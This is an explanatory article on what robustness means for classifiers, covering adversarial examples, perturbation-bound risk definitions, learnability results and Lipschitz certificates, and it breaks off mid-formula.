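# What It Means for a Classifier to Be Robust: Perturbation Bounds, the Converse Requirement, and Agreement on Dissimilar Inputs

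## Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Spam filters classify emails and medical software classifies scans, but much of the research on classifier robustness uses photographs, where a person can check the answer by looking. Robustness is, loosely, how dependable a classifier's answers stay when its inputs vary, whether by accident or because somebody wants to cause a mistake. Researchers have defined robustness precisely in several ways, and a model can satisfy one definition while failing another. Comparing these definitions requires some knowledge of what a classifier computes and how to measure the distance between two images.

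### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour photograph, which a computer stores as 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Researchers often rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. The numbers, written in one long row, form the input vector x. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so x has 3,072 entries.

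The simplest classifier computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class. Its formula is f(x) = Wx + b, where each row of the table W holds the weights for one class and b holds one constant per class. The Stanford slides include an example with an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat score is 0.2·56 − 0.5·231 + 0.1·24 + 2.0·2 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, the highest of the three classes, so the classifier labels the image a dog.

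A neural network adds more steps before this one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a non-linear function. (A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The last layer produces the **scores** f(x), also called logits, with one number per class. The activations of the layer just before the scores are the **representation** R(x), and the scores depend on the image only through them. The layer sizes listed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) imply that AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, has a representation of 4,096 numbers and produces 1,000 scores.

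Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so classifiers usually convert them into probabilities with a function called **softmax**. It raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides by the total, which makes the values add up to 1. The Stanford slides apply it to the scores for a photograph of a cat:

| Class | Score | e to the score | Probability |
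|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| Car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| Frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The **label** h(x) is the class with the highest score, here "car". Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this class also has the highest probability. That probability, here 0.87, is the model's confidence.

The **margin** is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, here 5.1 − 3.2 = 1.9. The label cannot change until the margin has shrunk to zero. The ratio between the two largest probabilities is e to the power of the margin, here about 6.7. Confidence depends on the overall scale of the scores, so it can rise without the model getting any better at recognizing cats or cars. Doubling all three scores in the table would leave the label unchanged but raise the confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98.

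To say that "car" is the wrong answer, we need to compare the model with a second function, the **true labelling** c, which gives the correct class of every input. Here c(x) is "cat" and h(x) is "car". Nobody can write c down as a formula, so in practice human judgement stands in for it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that, as a result, although a program can search for inputs on which a model's error measure is large, a person has to look at the result and decide whether the image still shows an ordinary cat.

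For some inputs, such as a screen of static, c has no sensible value, though a model may still confidently assign them a class. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* distinguishes these "rubbish class" inputs from altered photographs that still have a correct class.

Notation varies between papers. Carlini and Wagner write Z(x) for the scores, C(x) for the label and C*(x) for the correct label, while Szegedy and colleagues use f for the label and φ(x) for the activations of any layer.

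### Measuring the distance between two images

Two images of the same size are vectors of the same length, so the distance between them can be computed from the differences between their corresponding entries. Most papers use one of two distances. The **ℓ2 distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The **ℓ∞ distance** is the largest absolute difference in any single entry.

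‖x − x′‖₂ = √( (x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)² )

‖x − x′‖∞ = max( |x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ| )

Suppose a grey image of three pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), has two altered copies. Copy A is (0.30, 0.50, 0.70), which differs from x by 0.10, 0 and 0.20. Its ℓ2 distance from x is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22, and its ℓ∞ distance is 0.20. Copy B is (0.35, 0.65, 0.75), which differs from x by 0.15 at every pixel. Its ℓ2 distance is √(3 × 0.0225) ≈ 0.26, and its ℓ∞ distance is 0.15. So A is closer to x in ℓ2 distance, but B is closer in ℓ∞ distance.

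The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances describe different attackers. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but none by more than ε. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances are also on different scales. Changing all n entries of an image by the same amount δ gives an ℓ∞ distance of δ but an ℓ2 distance of δ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and the square root of that is about 388. If every entry changes by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.004 and the ℓ2 distance is about 1.5. An ℓ2 distance of 1.5 is tiny for such images, since *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical ℓ2 distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large benchmark collection, at about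 130. The same distance would be close to the maximum possible for the three-pixel image.

Carlini and Wagner also use a third measure, which counts the altered pixels. They stress that no such measure perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person. How much that matters depends on what the distance is used for.

### A panda that becomes a gibbon

The best-known demonstration in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They added a faint pattern resembling coloured static to a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two photographs look the same to a person. When given the static alone, GoogLeNet labelled it a nematode with 8.2% confidence, so the static was not a hidden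 image of a gibbon.

The pattern changed each entry of the image by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale. Cameras and file formats routinely discard differences below that precision, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that there is therefore no good reason for a classifier to respond to them.

Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is short:

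x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss that training tries to reduce, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient for each value and moves that value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The gradient comes from the same calculation used to train the network, so the attack takes very little computation.

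Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score, w·x, to explain why such small changes add up to a large effect. An attacker who moves each of the n pixel values by ε, in the direction of the sign of its weight, raises the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This increase grows with n, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε.

Suppose the car and cat scores from the earlier table came from a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images. The gap between the scores would be a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values. If the weights had an average size of 0.1, changing each value by 0.01 could shift the gap by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 3.1, which is more than enough to eliminate a margin of 1.9. Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect on the gap, because the increases and decreases it causes would mostly cancel.

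Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues think they behave linearly enough for the argument to apply to them. Their evidence is that the crude attack often works. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier wrong on 99.9% of the test images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

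*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a rival explanation of why the attack succeeds. Ilyas and colleagues hold that networks learn patterns that really do predict the class but that people fail to notice. They trained a model only on adversarial examples, and it still performed well on unaltered images. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that the perturbations are meaningless except to the network under attack.

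### The first reports

Szegedy and colleagues had reported the effect in 2013 and named it "adversarial examples". Their method was slower and more exact than the gradient sign. Given an image and a chosen wrong class, they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network output that class. They altered various photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.0065 over 64 examples. They found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

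A network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller change in a well-chosen direction. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left them hardly readable, and their classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of around 0.06, less than a tenth as large, brought accuracy down to zero. Tests with random noise will therefore not reveal the problem.

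Altered images made for one network can also cause errors in another. In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. They then took adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half and magnified the distortion to 0.1. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of equal strength.

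The 2013 paper does not have sole priority. In the course slides *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Gokhale also credits Biggio and colleagues for work in the same year and lists precursors going back to 2004. But the 2013 paper set off an enormous literature. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers. He gave the talk about four years after a standard attack from 2020 had made defences comparable, and he judged that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had plateaued over that period.

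Carlini and Wagner state the usual definition, in which an adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gives a label other than c(x), the correct label of the *original* image. The definition does not refer to the correct label of x′ itself. It assumes that the change is too small to alter what the image shows, which is clearly true in the panda example but becomes less clear as the permitted distance grows.

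### Three ideas of robustness

One idea of robustness, which the panda example suggests, is that a small change to the input should not change the output much. Szegedy and colleagues had expected this of a network that recognises objects well, reasoning that a small perturbation cannot change what an image depicts. Most of the field uses some version of this idea, the perturbation-bound definition.

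The converse requirement is that if two inputs receive close outputs, the inputs should themselves be close. Cases like those in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) make this requirement appealing. Ordinary networks can give nearly the same representation to two images that look nothing alike, but in networks trained against small perturbations, images with matching representations tended to look alike.

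A third view, based on the purpose of recognition, is that a model is robust if it confidently gives two very different inputs the same correct label, because such a model is hard to fool. Any useful classifier must do this to some extent. According to Stanford CS231n, every pixel changes when the camera moves, so two photographs of one cat from different sides can be far apart by either distance measure.

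For those two photographs, the converse requirement seems to conflict with the view that values agreement. Whether the conflict is real depends on what "output" means: the label, the scores or the representation. Two labels are either the same or different, so if the output is the label, the converse requirement would forbid a model from calling both photographs "cat" unless they were close together, and no useful classifier could comply.

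The choice of output matters for small changes too. A perturbation that raised GoogLeNet's confidence in the panda from 57.7% to 99% would change the scores considerably but not the label, so the model would pass a test on labels but might fail one on scores. If the output is the representation, a network like AlexNet can label both photographs "cat" while giving them quite different sets of 4,096 numbers.

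## The perturbation-bound definition and its three versions

Under the perturbation-bound definition, a model is robust at an input x if no input within distance ε of x changes its output. With the label as the output, the condition is

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around x. The **robust radius** is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model labels differently:

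r(x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : h(x′) ≠ h(x) }

The model is robust at x for every ε below the robust radius r(x) and for no ε above it. For example, a model might label numbers "below" or "above" using a threshold of 0.6. Its robust radius is 0.1 at x = 0.7 but only 0.01 at x = 0.61, although it labels both inputs "above".

The robust radius of a neural network is much harder to find. An attack that finds a differently labelled image at a distance of 0.3 shows that r(x) is at most 0.3, but an attack that finds nothing leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, therefore lay down as a postulate that robustness depends only on the model and the classification problem, never on a particular tool for assessing it. The success rate of an attack is then just an estimate. A guaranteed lower bound on r(x)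 requires a proof, and Lipschitz constants provide one kind. (Tibo and colleagues call r(x) the classifier's margin, which is a different quantity from the gap between the two highest scores.)

### Three meanings of failure

The condition above compares the new label with the old one, which may be wrong. An attacker who changes a wrong label might correct it. Carlini and Wagner's definition avoids this problem by replacing the old label with c(x), the correct label of the original image. Another option is c(x′), the correct label of the altered image.

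Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by this choice. In each version, the model fails at x if some x′ within distance ε satisfies the condition:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The name "corrupted instance" fits a situation where the classifier receives a damaged copy of x and has to recover the original's label. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it. For each version, the **risk** is the probability that the model fails at a randomly drawn x.

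*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". "Constant in the ball" sounds like the prediction-change version, but its formula compares h(x′) with c(x), so the model has to be both constant over the ball and right about x.

Diochnos and colleagues list the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues under prediction change, and Madry and colleagues' work on training networks against attacks under corrupted instance. They find the error-region version implicit in Gilmer and colleagues' study of data spread evenly over a sphere. Wang, Webb and Rainforth write in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that measures of robustness at a single input usually rely on prediction change, while adversarial accuracy, the share of a test set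 that a model gets right under attack, relies on corrupted instance.

The three versions often agree, which is why many papers never say which one they mean. If the model labels x correctly, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same condition. If no change within ε alters the true class, which they call truth proximity, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same condition. Both assumptions hold for the panda photograph. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers truth proximity generally reasonable for CIFAR-10, where classes such as "boat" and "dog" lie far apart, but less so for MNIST, where a handwritten three can easily become an eight.

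Even without those assumptions, the prediction-change risk is never larger than the corrupted-instance risk. If h(x′) differs from h(x), at least one of these two labels must differ from c(x), and both x and x′ lie in the ball. The corrupted-instance failures are the model's ordinary mistakes together with its prediction-change failures. The corrupted-instance risk can be larger or smaller than the error-region risk.

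The error-region version is the hardest to measure. Testing for prediction change requires only the model, with no correct labels. Testing for a corrupted instance also requires the correct label of x, which every test set supplies. But test sets don't include c(x′), so a person has to judge every altered image. Wang and colleagues call this version "typically not measurable" for that reason and use corrupted instance instead. Diochnos and colleagues answer that defining a risk and estimating it are separate questions. They define risk by the error region and accept the other versions as approximations to it.

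### A worked example

Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that the probability of any subinterval is its length. The true class is "above" when x is at least 0.5 and "below" otherwise, and ε is 0.05. The table gives the three risks for the model with its threshold at 0.6, for a perfect model, and for a **constant classifier** that labels every input "below".

| Model | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
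|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Perfect model (threshold at 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Constant classifier ("below") | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The model with its threshold at 0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker who can move x by up to 0.05 can change the model's label for any x from 0.55 to 0.65, so the prediction-change risk is 0.10. This excludes inputs from 0.50 to 0.55, where the model is wrong and the attacker cannot change its answer. The corrupted-instance risk includes them, so it covers 0.50 to 0.65. The error-region risk covers 0.45 to 0.65, because the attacker can reach a point between 0.5 and 0.6 from anywhere in that range. The additional failures are the inputs just below 0.5. If the attacker moves x from 0.48 to 0.52, the true class becomes "above" while the model still answers "below". The corrupted-instance version counts that answer as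 correct because it compares it with the true class of 0.48, not 0.52.

The perfect model labels every input correctly, altered or not, so its error-region risk is zero. Its risk is 0.10 under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions. All of these failures come from inputs within 0.05 of the true boundary, where an alteration can change the correct label. A non-zero risk under either version therefore doesn't prove that the model is defective.

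The constant classifier is useless, yet its prediction-change risk is zero because its prediction never changes. Its corrupted-instance risk equals its ordinary error rate of 0.5, because an attack cannot add errors. Under the error-region version, an attacker can add a further 0.05 to the risk by moving inputs from just below 0.5 to just above it.

In the corrupted-instance column, the perfect model's risk grows as 2ε while the constant classifier's stays at 0.5, so the constant classifier has the lower risk for any ε between 0.25 and 0.5. Gourdeau proves a similar result for inputs made of n bits, with distance measured as the number of bits that differ. The true labelling there is a monotone conjunction, which answers "yes" only if every bit on a fixed list is 1. If all inputs are equally likely and an attacker can flip one bit, always answering "no" has a lower corrupted-instance risk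 than the true labelling. For a list of three bits, the risk is 1/8 for always answering "no" and 1/2 for the true labelling.

Diochnos and colleagues also define an average version of each measure, the expected distance from a random x to the nearest failure. For the threshold at 0.6, the averages are 0.26, 0.255 and 0.205, in the order of the table's columns. An average can be misleading, though. The constant classifier gets half of the inputs wrong, but its average is still infinite for both corrupted instance and prediction change, because inputs below 0.5 have no failure at any distance.

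Monotone conjunctions can produce much larger gaps. Suppose the true list has five bits and a model has learned a list of fifty that includes those five. On a random input, about 25 of the fifty bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to change the model's "no" to a "yes", so the average prediction-change distance is about 25. To produce an error, the attacker only has to make the true answer "yes" while the model still answers "no", which takes 2.5 flips on average. Diochnos and colleagues show that this happens in practice with Find-S, a textbook algorithm that starts with every bit on the list and removes a bit only when an example rules it out. A model that has seen too few examples keeps too many bits, so it appears more robust by the prediction-change measure than a model that has learned the true list.

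### Stability, robustness and accuracy

Some researchers use two terms where others use one. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier *stable* on x if no manipulation available to the attacker changes the predicted label, and *robust* on x if it is stable and also labels x correctly. The paper separates the two because a model that always predicts the same class is stable against every attacker but has no predictive power. In the terms used above, stability means no prediction-change failure, and robustness means no corrupted-instance failure. Other papers call robustness in this sense astuteness.

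Tibo and colleagues, by contrast, postulate that robustness is "orthogonal to accuracy" and accept the consequence that a constant classifier is always maximally robust. They treat robustness and accuracy as separate, though not necessarily conflicting, goals that a researcher should measure separately and then combine.

They combine accuracy and robustness in a simple bound, which applies to random perturbations rather than a worst-case attacker. Suppose a model has accuracy α on ordinary data, a random perturbation changes its label with probability δ, and the perturbation changes the true class with probability η. Then its accuracy on the perturbed data is at least α − δ − η. For example, if a model has 95% accuracy and noise changes its label 3% of the time and the true class 1% of the time, it classifies at least 91% of the perturbed inputs correctly. For a constant classifier, δ is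 zero, but α is so low that the bound guarantees little accuracy.

Gourdeau and colleagues want robustness to mean agreement with the true labelling, which they distinguish from how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. They argue that an attacker's power should come from finding inputs where the model and the true labelling differ. On this view, a definition is defective if the true labelling itself can fail to be robust under it, and only the error-region version avoids this in general.

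Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Someone who reports both accuracy and stability loses little by calling stability "robustness", but if a single number has to stand for both, a constant classifier gets the top score. The case for fidelity is not only about terminology, though, because accuracy and stability, even together, compare h with c only at the original inputs. They therefore cannot detect the error at 0.52 in the worked example.

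*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026), the most recent restatement of the three versions, extends them to quantum computing. The input is a state, which may be an ordinary vector or the physical state of a quantum device, and the perturbation may be an attack or noise in the hardware. The formulas are unchanged, and the distance can be, for example, the trace distance, which measures how well any experiment could tell two quantum states apart. Liu calls a perturbation *relevant* if it changes the true class and *irrelevant* if it does not, so truth proximity means that every perturbation within ε is irrelevant. Liu includes the error-region version mainly for completeness, because the true class of a perturbed state is usually unknown. Liu also gives examples with two common kinds of quantum noise, bit flips and depolarisation,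 in which training a model against one kind makes it less robust to the other.

Liu also proposes a formula that links accuracy and stability under a given perturbation. If A is the accuracy on ordinary inputs and S is the share of inputs whose label survives the perturbation, then the share of perturbed inputs that still receive the original's correct label is

A′ = A·S + (1 − A)·(1 − S)

With A = 0.95 and S = 0.97, A′ is about 0.92. If A is below one half, greater stability lowers A′. At A = 0.4, raising S from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers A′ from 0.48 to 0.42, because most of the labels that the model now keeps are wrong.

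Liu states the formula for cases where every class is equally common in the data and in the model's predictions, but this condition does not guarantee that the formula holds. With two classes, the formula is exact if mistakes and label changes occur independently. Suppose instead that a balanced model is wrong on 10% of inputs, and that the perturbation corrects exactly those predictions and changes no others. Then A and S are both 0.9 and the true A′ is 1, but the formula gives 0.82. Independence is a strong assumption because real mistakes often lie near a model's decision boundary, where labels also change most easily.

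### What a learner can achieve under the error-region version

Although a perfect classifier has no error-region risk, a nearly perfect one can have a lot. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for inputs of n bits, all equally likely. For any task and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who flips about 1.17·√n bits can raise the risk to 50%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 bits, just over 1% of the input. This is possible because in a space with so many dimensions, even a small error region lies close to half of all inputs. They caution that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce photographs or speech.

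Gourdeau and colleagues ask how many examples an algorithm needs to find a model with low error-region risk. They use the standard from ordinary learning theory, where a class of functions is efficiently learnable if the number of examples needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n, whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that under the error-region version, no class meets this standard even if the attacker can flip only one bit, except trivial classes with at most two functions that disagree everywhere.

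For example, suppose the true labelling copies either the first bit of the input or the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. Every example then has the same label under both candidates, so a learner cannot tell from any number of examples which one is true. A learner that picks either candidate has no ordinary error. But if the attacker flips the first bit, the candidates disagree, and any answer the model gives is wrong under one of them. The model's error-region risk is therefore one half or more for at least one candidate. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the information needed to choose between the candidates is not in the data.

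That distribution is contrived. Gourdeau and colleagues show that when inputs are evenly distributed, monotone conjunctions are learnable if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and not learnable from a reasonable number of examples if it grows faster. The impossibility proof uses two conjunctions with separate lists of bits of equal length. If each list has 40 bits, a random input satisfies a given list about once in a trillion times, so any realistic sample contains only "no" labels and fits both conjunctions equally well. Yet about half of all inputs have at least 20 of the 40 bits on a given list set to 1. An attacker who can flip 20 bits can complete the list for those inputs, and the two conjunctions almost always disagree on the results. Gourdeau later showed that the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number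 of bits the attacker can flip.

Robust learning can also be computationally hard when ordinary learning is easy. The proof starts with any problem that is computationally hard to learn in the ordinary sense. It repeats each input bit several times, so that a few flips cannot change the majority value, and adds the correct label as one extra bit at the end. Ordinary learning is then trivial because a model can read the label from the last bit. A robust learner still has to solve the original problem because the attacker can flip that bit. The same argument works for the corrupted-instance version.

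A learner that can ask for the true label of any input can learn a monotone conjunction exactly, and therefore robustly. Gourdeau finds that robust learning still requires exponential resources if the learner can only ask for the labels of individual points near the training examples. A stronger query asks whether the model and the truth agree everywhere within a given distance of a training example, and returns a counterexample if they do not. With this query, robust learning becomes possible for many classes under any distribution if the distance equals the attacker's limit, but it is impossible for a wide variety of classes if the distance is any shorter.

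These theorems show that ordinary training data can fail to determine how a model should behave on altered inputs. They do not rule out robust image classifiers, because photographs, unlike random strings of bits, have regularities that practical learners exploit. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring a classifier to be correct on an entire ball around each point may be too strict.

### One radius for all inputs

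The standard definition also uses one ε for every input, although some inputs lie much closer to another class than others do. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, illustrate this problem with three points. A and B belong to different classes and lie close together, while C lies far from the other class. If ε is large, the balls around A and B overlap, and no classifier can be robust and correct at both. If ε is small enough to keep those balls apart, a classifier can count as robust at C with a much smaller margin than is possible there.

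In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) give an example in which the points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly and lies 0.1 from each of the two left-hand points, the largest margin possible for both. It also lies only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), although the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. A test with ε = 0.1 cannot distinguish this boundary from one that bends upwards on the right and stays farther from (1, 0.9).

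If ε is too large, the most robust classifier can differ greatly from the most accurate one. Chowdhury and Urner construct a task whose classes are fully separated, but on which the most accurate classifier and the one with the lowest corrupted-instance risk disagree on half of all inputs as soon as ε even slightly exceeds the safe value. They also show how to choose a safe ε. If at most 1% of the data lie within ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, then that classifier's corrupted-instance risk and the most robust classifier's ordinary error are each within one percentage point of the best possible.

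Their main proposal is to let the radius vary, so that the model should give a constant, correct label on the largest ball around x on which an ideal classifier does so. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri instead protect every point closer to x than to any input of another class, a region that reaches halfway to the other class. Their ideal classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. They prove that it is as accurate over these regions as any classifier can be on unaltered data, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input. They also show that some simple methods approach this ideal as data accumulate. One such method gives each input the most common label among its nearest training examples, provided the number of neighbors used grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples.

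On the threshold task, a perfect model passes under both proposals, but a nearly perfect one can have a very different risk under each. A model with its threshold at 0.501 instead of 0.5 fails Chowdhury and Urner's condition at every input above 0.5, because the ideal ball around each of them reaches down to 0.5 and so crosses the model's threshold. Its risk is therefore 0.5, although its error is only 0.001. Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's rule, the protected region extends only halfway to 0.5, and the model fails only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.502.

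A varying radius also brings back the measurement problem of the error-region version, because the correct radius depends on where the true boundary lies. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge this and suggest using a radius of at most half the distance from each example to the nearest example with a different label, so that balls around examples with different labels never overlap. But this estimate can be too large where the data are sparse. On the threshold task, if the nearest "below" example to x = 0.55 is at 0.2, half the distance is 0.175, and a ball of that radius extends down to 0.375, past the true boundary at 0.5.

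## Lipschitz bounds on input and output distance

A guaranteed lower bound on the robust radius r(x) requires a limit on how fast the model's scores can change. The usual limit is the **Lipschitz constant**, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.3. The bound is *global* if it covers every pair of inputs, and *local* if it covers only pairs of a particular x and an x′ within some distance of it. A local constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller.

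The outputs in the Lipschitz condition have to be scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that labels jump at a decision boundary, so a model that uses more than one label cannot satisfy the condition in its labels. The condition sets only an upper bound on the distance between outputs, so distant inputs may still share an output, which the converse requirement forbids.

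### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose the model picks class i at x, and let j be any other class. An attacker adds δ to the input, which changes the scores by v = f(x + δ) − f(x). Class j then gains vⱼ − vᵢ on class i. For any numbers a and b, (a − b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two expressions is (a + b)². Taking square roots and then applying the Lipschitz condition gives

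vⱼ − vᵢ ≤ √2·‖v‖₂ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖₂

Class j starts behind class i by at least the margin m. It cannot catch up until √2·L·‖δ‖₂ reaches m, so

r(x) ≥ m / (√2·L)

With m = 0.8 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.8/1.414 ≈ 0.57. The smallest change in the scores that closes a gap of 0.8 lowers the top score by 0.4 and raises the runner-up by 0.4. This change has size √(0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.57, and because L is 1, the input has to move at least as far.

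The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 distance. If L relates ℓ∞ distances, each score can change by L·‖δ‖∞ and the gap can shrink by twice that, so the guaranteed radius is m/(2L), or 0.4 in the example. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, covers the whole family of such distances. The same reasoning works with any distance between inputs, and Brau and colleagues describe an application to text in which the distance is a count of edits.

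Once L is known, computing the certificate requires only a single run of the model, because the margin can be read from the scores. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report **certified robust accuracy**, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a margin above √2·L·ε. This is a lower bound on the share of test inputs without a corrupted-instance failure, because an input without a certificate may still be robust.

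### Why L alone measures nothing

Multiplying all the scores in the example by 10 also multiplies every output distance by 10, so L becomes 10 and the margin becomes 8. The guaranteed radius is still 8/(√2·10) ≈ 0.57, and the labels and the true robust radius stay the same. Dividing the scores by 1,000 would give a very small L but the same guaranteed radius.

A large margin is just as uninformative without L. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

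Even the ratio of m to L can be a misleading measure of robustness. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the label, the margin or the softmax probabilities, so the model is exactly as robust as before, but L can become much larger. For example, if a model with ten classes has L = 1 and we add 50 times the first pixel value to each score, L rises to more than 150, and the certificate for m = 0.8 falls from 0.57 to less than 0.004.

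The constant classifier gives a limiting case. If its scores never change, L is zero, the best possible value.

UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* reports average local Lipschitz constants and accuracy under attack for several training methods. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a constant of 425.71 and 0% accuracy under attack. TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for nearby images, gave 13.05 and 48.58% at its strongest setting. The association between lower constants and higher accuracy under attack is strong at these extremes but does not hold throughout. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, a method that penalises gradients had a constant of 886.75 and 62.14% accuracy under attack, while TRADES at its weakest setting had a larger constant, 2,144.66, and higher accuracy, 79.90%.

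### A steep score function can be robust

A large margin relative to L is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Suppose every input lies either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, and a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a single score s(x). Let s be −1 up to 0.499, rise in a straight line to +1 at 0.501, and stay there. The slope of the rise is 1,000, so L = 1,000. For a single score, the guaranteed radius is |s(x)|/L, which is 0.001 at every input. But the label changes only at 0.5, so the true robust radius is at least 0.4 at every input.

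*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this, a function that jumps from one value to the other halfway between two training points. The function has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but its local constant around each training point is zero up to the jump.

The score x − 0.5 would give the same labels as s. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its certificate, |x − 0.5|, equals the robust radius exactly. Every two-class model has an equivalent score of this kind, which is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Steepness therefore depends on the choice of score, not on the labels. But calculating that distance for a neural network means solving the original problem of finding the robust radius.

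A local bound avoids much of the difficulty. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, so a global constant mostly reflects the transitions. For a model that picks class i at x, they guarantee the label against any δ with

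‖δ‖₂ ≤ min { R, minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Gⱼ(R) }

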